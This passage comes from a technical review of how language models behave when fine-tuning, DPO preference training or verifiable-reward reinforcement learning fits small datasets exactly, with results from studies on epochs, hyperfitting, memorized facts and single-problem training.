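Olmo3-7B's test accuracy more than doubled as it approached an exact fit, then stayed level. Its training loss also approached zero, so the model interpolated its training data in the strict sense rather than only reaching perfect token accuracy. Over the same range, its held-out loss rose substantially and its predictions on held-out examples became more confident.

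The other two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, peaked at 16 and 8 epochs respectively, just before each reached an exact fit, and then did worse. By 128 epochs, Qwen3-4B had lost more than half of its peak accuracy, though it still did better than after one epoch on 51,200 examples. The table can't show whether the extra epochs caused these declines, because each doubling of the epochs also halved the number of examples.

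Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 updates. Training on 1,600 examples for 16 epochs instead of 4 raised average accuracy from 22.1 to 35.5 percent. At 16 epochs, using 1,600 examples instead of 400 raised it from 26.1 to 35.5 percent. More data therefore helped when the model also saw each example often enough. When the solutions came from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, more data at 16 epochs made almost no difference.

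### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

The training examples don't need to reach the right answer. Kopiczko and colleagues split the Qwen3-8B solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3 percent on GPQA, compared with 23.4 percent for the model trained on correct ones. It was also slightly ahead on AIME 2024 (40.0 to 37.3) and slightly behind on AIME 2025 (33.3 to 34.2). Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may be more useful to learn from.

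This resembles the experiments in which image networks fitted wrong labels and still classified new images well, except that a long solution with a wrong answer may contain hundreds of sound steps, while a wrong label contains nothing useful. The result suggests that the model learned how to work through a long solution, and that this mattered more than the answers it memorized.

Olmo3-7B learned, in part, to finish its answers. After one epoch, it finished only 24 percent of them within the 30,000-token limit, even though no training example was longer than 10,000 tokens. After 32 epochs, it finished 89 percent. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so finishing more often raises the score even if the reasoning is no better.

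A separate breakdown of 792 GPQA answers from each run shows how much this matters. Its scores are slightly higher than those in the main comparison.

| Epochs | Finished answers | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. If the single-epoch model had finished every answer and been right 43 percent of the time, it would have beaten the 16-epoch model. That estimate is somewhat high, since the questions it finished may have been the easier ones. Kopiczko and colleagues don't report accuracy on finished answers for the AIME problems, where better reasoning could account for more of the gain. Still, the GPQA results fit their suggestion that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has.

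They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, to check whether repetition damaged the model's general knowledge. Training for many epochs on 200 examples lowered the score less than the same number of updates on new examples. But MMLU compares the probabilities of the answer choices, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model had become worse at following instructions.

### Hyperfitting

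A model can also write better after exactly fitting text unrelated to its task. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. After 20 epochs, training loss was near zero, which they call hyperfitting.

They then had the models continue 300 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text, always choosing the most probable next token. Ordinary pretrained models tend to repeat themselves when they generate text this way. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text, and the table shows how often they preferred the model's version or rated the two equal. These figures are from the longer test, in which the text ran to 256 tokens.

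| Model | Original, most probable token | Original, random sampling | Hyperfitted, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | – | 52.4% |

Random sampling is the fairer comparison because people seldom use a pretrained model without it. Compared with random sampling, hyperfitting improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by only 4.4 percentage points. On texts half as long, it didn't help that model (50.1 percent, compared with 50.5 for random sampling).

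Held-out loss became far worse. On the original texts, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 2.57 to 4.63 nats per token, and its perplexity (the exponential of loss) rose from 13.1 to 103. The average probability it assigned to its most likely token rose from 48 to 74 percent, even on text unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. In one news passage, it assigned almost no probability to "Manchester", then assigned 92.8 percent to "United" once "Manchester" had appeared. Neither word occurs in the fine-tuning set.

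The hyperfitted models rarely reproduced the text they had memorized. Fewer than 2 percent of their texts shared a run of more than 10 tokens with the fine-tuning set, and blocking longer copied runs hardly affected the ratings. The order of the training passages also mattered: when Carlsson and colleagues trained on the same passages in a different order, about 30 percent of the model's top predictions changed.

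*Beyond Temperature* reproduced the effect, mainly with TinyLlama, and tested whether hyperfitting just makes a model more confident. Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens a model's probabilities without changing their order, made the original model as confident as the hyperfitted one. But the original model still repeated 60 percent of its word pairs, compared with 14 percent for the hyperfitted model. Hyperfitting had changed the order, and the two models' most probable tokens differed 43 percent of the time. Permanently boosting the 500 tokens that had gained most didn't reproduce the effect, which suggests that the changes depend on context. No one appears to have published a failed replication, but it is still unclear why fitting a few passages exactly should improve the order of tokens elsewhere.

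A model stuck in a loop can't finish an answer. If the unfinished answers in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments were mostly loops, hyperfitting and their reasoning results could share a cause. They don't report what those answers contained, so this is only a guess.

### Costs of extra epochs

Repeating examples looks less useful in commercial fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models and a smaller one on 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. Held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, and on the harder tasks it had risen by 40 to 120 percent by the eighth.

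A customer-approved automated judge rated how well the models did their tasks, and its ratings did not fall as the loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues say in one place that the ratings held or rose through eight epochs and in another that they did not improve, so any gain was probably small. The judge was not fully independent, because O'Neill and colleagues had built the training data by revising responses until the same judge passed them.

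The models got worse at following other instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support dataset, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with extra epochs in about half the cases. One run with a constant learning rate scored even lower, so some of the decline may come from long training at a high learning rate rather than from repetition itself.

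Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with passes over 10,000 lowered held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. Held-out loss also rose with repetition in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, so their results don't contradict this. The studies differ mainly in how much the models could improve. Pretrained models that rarely finish an answer can improve a great deal just by learning the format. The 8-billion-parameter models in the Baseten study already followed instructions fairly well, so they had more existing ability to lose.

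O'Neill and colleagues also found that, among one-epoch runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, those with lower held-out loss usually received better ratings. This pattern did not hold when the models trained repeatedly on the same examples.

The benefit of repetition may not last through later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) concludes that the advantage Kopiczko and colleagues found is fragile under further fine-tuning because the solutions are repeated. Models trained this way seemed to lose mathematical ability, but brief training on chat responses unrelated to mathematics restored it, so further training had probably suppressed the ability rather than erased it. The same paper cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which training for more epochs gave better results right after fine-tuning but worse results after later reinforcement learning.

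### Memorized answers to new questions

Facts are a harder test than style or format, because a newly invented fact can't have been in the pretraining data. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to train models on recent news and facts about made-up people, such as the weight of a person named Zihipel (189 pounds). After up to 30 epochs, three OpenAI models answered 91 to 100 percent of the training questions correctly. Google's Gemini models learned almost nothing, perhaps because of how Google's service fine-tuned them.

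| Model | Invented people: training questions | Same questions reworded | News: training questions | Same questions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 35% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 100% | 56% |

The models did much worse when they had to use a fact instead of repeating it. On questions such as whether Zihipel weighs more than 150 pounds, the largest gain from fine-tuning was 7 percentage points. The models showed no clear improvement on questions that compared two people. They also gave memorized answers to questions that should have had no answer. A model that had learned the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 gave the same temperature for the same date in 2030.

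These results come from closed models that were among the leading ones in 2024, which makes them unusually direct evidence that such models can memorize a small fine-tuning set. But Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy, not training loss, so the results don't establish an exact fit in the strict sense. They also found that accuracy on reworded questions kept rising for several epochs after the models had memorized the training questions.

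### Comparison with benign overfitting

In these experiments, the loss on new fine-tuning examples or new text rose well above its minimum, so overfitting was not benign by that measure. Overfitting can look more benign when measured by error rate, as in the theorems about classifiers. In *Beyond Temperature*, the share of held-out tokens the model got wrong remained fairly stable while held-out loss rose sharply.

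The theorems apply less directly to success on reasoning problems than to held-out loss. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts another model's exact words, so a model that solves problems correctly in different words can have a high loss. The test problems also come from a different source than the training examples. A model can therefore get better at solving problems while getting worse at predicting the kind of text it was trained to imitate.

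The pretrained starting point matters too. Most theorems about exact linear fits start from zero, but the effect of a different start is easy to work out. Let $w_0$ be the starting coefficients, $w^*$ the best ones, $X$ the matrix of training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the noise in the training responses. If gradient descent on squared error continues until it fits the data exactly, the remaining error in the coefficients is

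$$w_{\text{final}} - w^* = (I-P)(w_0 - w^*) + X^{+}\varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ keeps only the directions that the training inputs span, and $X^{+}\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the coefficients that reproduces the noise. When training starts from zero, the first term is the part of $w^*$ that the examples don't determine, and 400 examples determine very little in a space with billions of dimensions. When training starts close to $w^*$, that term is already small. A model can then fit a tiny dataset exactly and still predict well, because it learned most of what it needs before fine-tuning.

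The noise term is the same in both cases, so a good starting point doesn't reduce the error from fitting noise. A language model is not linear, and fine-tuning changes its internal features as well as how it uses them. But the equation illustrates why good results after an exact fit to 400 examples are weak evidence that the fit itself generalizes. Those results may come mainly from pretraining on trillions of tokens, which the model never came close to fitting exactly.

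### Production fine-tuning sets

Developers usually report much larger datasets for their own models than the ones in these experiments, and they make far fewer passes over the data. Kopiczko and colleagues surveyed published reports to collect the figures below for recent models.

| Model or experiment | Examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 | 16 |
| LIMA (2023) | 1,000 | 15 |
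| Llama 3 (2024) | – | "multiple" |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | a large curated set | 2–3 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | over 2 million | 2 |
| Hyperfitting | 2,000 | 20 |
| Olmo3-7B, 128-epoch run | 400 | 128 |

Some research models are still trained for many epochs on small datasets. LIMO, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained for 15 epochs on a curated dataset, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another reasoning model for 5 epochs that year.

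Olmo 3 allows a rough estimate of how close a production run comes to an exact fit. If we assume that its 2 million examples average 5,000 tokens, they contain 10 billion tokens. At 1.5 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 10.5 billion tokens, just enough for the whole set if it stored nothing else. Reasoning text may be easier to predict than ordinary text, in which case it would use less of the model's capacity.

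Kopiczko and colleagues found that token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples. On the same kind of data, Olmo3-7B reached 75.7 percent after one epoch and only 78.8 percent after two. The production run used different settings, so its token accuracy could differ, but it would have to be far higher for the model to be near interpolation.

The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose the size of their fine-tuning sets or the number of epochs, so they could have used smaller sets for more epochs. Exact fits are more likely in the versions that customers fine-tune themselves. A company with a few hundred examples can run them through a fine-tuning service for dozens of epochs, as Wu and colleagues did, and end up with a model that has memorized nearly all of them.

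## Preference training and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further on comparisons between responses, on tasks with checkable answers, or on both. An exact fit needs a different definition here, because neither kind of data has a text the model is meant to reproduce. For comparisons, it can mean ranking every training pair as the raters did or, more strictly, reaching the minimum loss. For tasks, it means earning full reward on every one.

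### Reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. If $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, the reward model's loss on the pair is

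$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When a reward model scores both responses in a pair equally, the loss is 0.693. A gap of 0.1 in favor of the preferred response ranks the pair correctly but lowers the loss only to 0.644, and a gap of 5 lowers it to 0.007. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly without fitting them exactly in the strict sense.

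The unlimited gap comes from having only one judgment per pair. If ten people compare the same two responses and eight prefer the first, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With a single rater, the best gap is infinite even if many other people would have disagreed.

As with other classifiers, overconfidence raises a reward model's loss on new data. If the model ranks 80 percent of new pairs correctly, its held-out loss is 0.50 when the scores of the two responses in every pair differ by 1.39, and 2.0 when they differ by 10.

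Little published evidence shows how many epochs reward models can be trained for before they overfit. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch because held-out loss clearly worsened with more. Even a single pass caused overfitting when OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together. Raters had ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so one response could appear in up to eight comparisons. OpenAI solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update. Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2023) also stopped reward-model training at one epoch for *Llama 2*, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Both reports are several years old, and neither gives results for each number of epochs.

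### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from that starting point. The best $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. The score gap for a pair therefore equals $\tau h$, where

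$$h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

is how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. Putting $\tau h$ into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, $-\ln\sigma(\tau h)$.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the penalty stops working when each pair has one fixed winner. For any positive $\tau$, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum at a finite value. Rearranging the definition of $h$ gives

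$$\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\,e^{-h},$$

which goes to zero as $h$ grows without limit. The optimum therefore gives the loser a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. A larger $\tau$ only makes the loss shrink faster as $h$ grows. The penalty does affect the optimum when raters disagree about the same pair. If a share $q$ of them prefer the first response, the best $h$ is $\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so doubling $\tau$ halves the shift.

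Real datasets usually record one judgment per pair, so they look unanimous even when people are not. If a fifth of raters would disagree with the majority on each pair, the recorded winner is the less popular response in about one pair in five. An exact fit to those pairs gives zero probability to the response that most people prefer.

Exact fitting pushes towards an extreme only in some settings. In linear regression, the minimum-norm rule has finite coefficients. A classifier chooses the same classes even when all its scores grow tenfold. In DPO, however, the growing scores are the language model's own log-probabilities, so their growth changes what the model writes.

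Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the result in toy problems with no language model. When one of three possible responses beat both others, DPO put all the probability on that response at every penalty strength they tried.

### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the winner's probability drops by a factor of 10 and the loser's by a factor of 1,000, $h$ rises by 4.6. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many papers that report this tendency. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may include some that no rater has compared.

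*ACPO* (2026) tracked the effect in models that handle both images and text. The implicit reward of a response measures how much more likely training has made it. For the preferred response, this reward rose at first and then fell back to about +2, while for the rejected response it fell to −25. Nearly all of the final gap therefore came from making the rejected response less likely. The preferred response was still somewhat more likely than in the starting model, so this was a milder case than one in which the likelihood of both responses collapses.

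### Early stopping and bounded losses

Stopping early keeps the gaps finite, but it is hard to tell when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that higher held-out DPO loss went with a better win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss therefore picked a worse model. Held-out loss is a similarly poor guide to judged quality in supervised fine-tuning.

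Ranking every training pair correctly does not necessarily harm a model. Lewis Tunstall and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. It ranked every training pair correctly after one epoch, but its benchmark scores were best after three epochs.

Preference training can produce high ranking accuracy whether it improves a model or badly damages it. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on a test in which a model uses software tools to help customers. One configuration improved the model's scores on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. A third made the model forget how to do airline and retail tasks. Ranking accuracy and the size of the gap between preferred and rejected responses were less useful for choosing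 a model than whether the preferred responses had become more likely than before training.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which has a finite target:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

This loss is zero when $h$ equals $1/(2\tau)$, and pushing the odds further raises it. The table gives the winner's probability at the optimum when only two responses are possible and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5.

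| Penalty strength $\tau$ | DPO, 80% of raters agree | DPO, all agree | IPO, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 |

A separate reward model can provide similar protection by accident. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularize reward models, so the scores never reach the infinite values that would fit the data best. If the score gap stops at 2, the winner's probability in the same example is 0.88 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.55 with $\tau = 10$, so the penalty has an effect again.

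A bounded loss limits the change only on the training pairs, so even updates aimed at a modest gap can change the model's answers to other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO significantly lowered scores on common-sense and mathematics tests that had little to do with the preference data.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

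In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks the result. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, has the model write several responses to the same problem and gives response $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

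Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one has a weight of −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the reward has no effect on the update. The reward therefore stops affecting training once the model reaches full reward, whereas the DPO loss always favors widening the gap between the odds of the preferred and rejected responses.

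Reinforcement learning differs from fitting a fixed dataset because the model writes new responses at each step. For any one problem, the average update therefore follows the gradient of the model's true chance of solving it, much as updates on fresh text follow the gradient of the true loss in pretraining. But the problems come from a fixed list, and developers may go through it many times. Repeated passes raise the success rate on that list, which can diverge from the success rate on new problems.

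An exact fit also requires much less of the model. The dataset specifies each problem's final answer but not the steps to reach it, and any solution that ends with the right answer earns full reward. If an answer takes 20 bits, the answers to 50,000 problems take a million bits, while a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 25 billion, so it has enough capacity to memorize them all. But a model can also earn full reward by solving every problem, and if the recorded answers are right, it then fits the data exactly without fitting any noise.

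### Training on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the only training problem was to find the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The recorded answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 responses.

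The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is small and specialized in mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. The next table shows average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | One problem | Two problems | 1,209 problems |
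|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

The single problem was the geometry problem for the first model and the wind problem for the other two.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was answering its training problem correctly nearly every time before step 100, but its test accuracy kept rising. When it was trained on the wind problem, its average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it was trained on the geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting became visible only after about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million responses, when the model began to answer the wind problem with unreadable text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems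 remained readable, and it scored 74 percent on MATH500 at step 1,860.

Most of the gain after the model had mastered the wind problem seems to depend on an extra loss term that rewards varied output. Without it, test accuracy hardly improved after step 150. This makes sense, because the reward has no effect when every response is correct. The extra term alone, with no reward for right answers, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0 to 63.4. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or on 1,209, to the model learning the expected answer format.

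They also changed the recorded answer, which makes a small test of label noise. With the original answer, 12.8, the model scored 74.8 on MATH500. When the answer was changed to 4, a wrong answer the model already gave sometimes, it learned to give 4 consistently and scored 57.0. When the answer was changed to 929725, the model never learned to produce it and scored 64.4. Fitting a wrong answer was worse than training on an answer the model never produced, but it still left the model well above its starting score of 36.0.

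The run on 1,209 problems repeated its data heavily, as the single-problem run did. At 128 problems per step, it made about 210 passes over the set in 2,000 steps. The model still had not mastered all 1,209 problems by then, and its test accuracy had stopped improving after about 1,000 steps. A run on 7,500 problems, with far fewer passes, averaged 36.7, only one point above the single-problem run.

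The results also depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved substantially even when training rewarded incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. The paper attributes such gains to answers the Qwen models had already memorized. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama gained only 1.5 points from training on one problem, which is a reason not to generalize from the Qwen results.

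### Reusing tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested reuse more systematically. They fixed the total amount of training on mathematics problems and varied how many times each problem was used, so runs with more repeats had fewer distinct problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly change accuracy on new problems, but at 100 times the model clearly overfitted.

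This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' run, in which the model saw one problem 256,000 times. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues reported the best point in each run, while Tan and colleagues compared accuracy at the end. The term that rewards varied output may also have delayed the damage.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. For the first five epochs, the success rate rose on both training problems and new ones. Over the remaining epochs, it rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent on the training problems but stayed at about 72 percent on new ones. Even after 20 epochs, the model was far from full reward on the training problems.

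The later epochs also made its solutions less varied. On two harder tests, accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between epochs 5 and 20, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. If the chance of solving a problem on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 256 attempts, that is 92 percent when $p$ is 1 percent and 23 percent when $p$ is 0.1 percent. A model can therefore lose rare solutions with hardly any change in its single-attempt accuracy.

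Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to further training on problems the model could already solve. Training on a correct response makes similar responses more likely, so the model uses fewer ways of solving a problem. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the starting model's.

Higher training reward doesn't guarantee better results on new problems. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a variant that periodically discards most of the change to the weights. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards on a Qwen and a Llama model, but it had no matching advantage on test problems.

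Forgetting may cause some of the trouble. *RLoop* (2025) found that models kept learning to solve new problems throughout training while losing the ability to solve others. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, explain that once a model has mastered a problem, that problem's reward no longer affects the updates, so changes made for other problems can erode the model's ability to solve it. They preserved this ability by returning to mastered problems from time to time, which raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points over GRPO on eight tests with images and text.

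The choice of problems also matters. In *Prompt replay* (2026), reusing problems that the model solved about half the time sped up early learning, but with heavy reuse, progress stalled sooner and the advantage eventually disappeared. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that, on simple counting problems, 100 examples of mixed difficulty worked about as well as 500 easy ones.

### Disclosed datasets and closed models

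Few developers publish both dataset sizes and the number of epochs for these stages. The table combines some published figures with those from the experiments above.

| Model or experiment | Stage | Data | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Reward model | 33,000 prompts | 1 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Reward model | 2.9 million comparisons | 1 |
| Zephyr (2023) | DPO | over 60,000 pairs | 3 |
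| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning | – | 1.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7,500 problems | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger set | Reinforcement learning | 1,209 problems | about 210 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, is by far the largest of these. It was trained for 1.6 epochs, well within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless for smaller models.

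The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose these figures either, or how much reward their models reach in training. A closed model could well rank all its preference pairs correctly, since Zephyr did so after one epoch with only 7 billion parameters. Full reward on every task seems less likely. Under GRPO and similar methods, problems that a model always solves contribute nothing to the reward signal, so developers have good reason to replace them with harder ones before the model masters the whole set.
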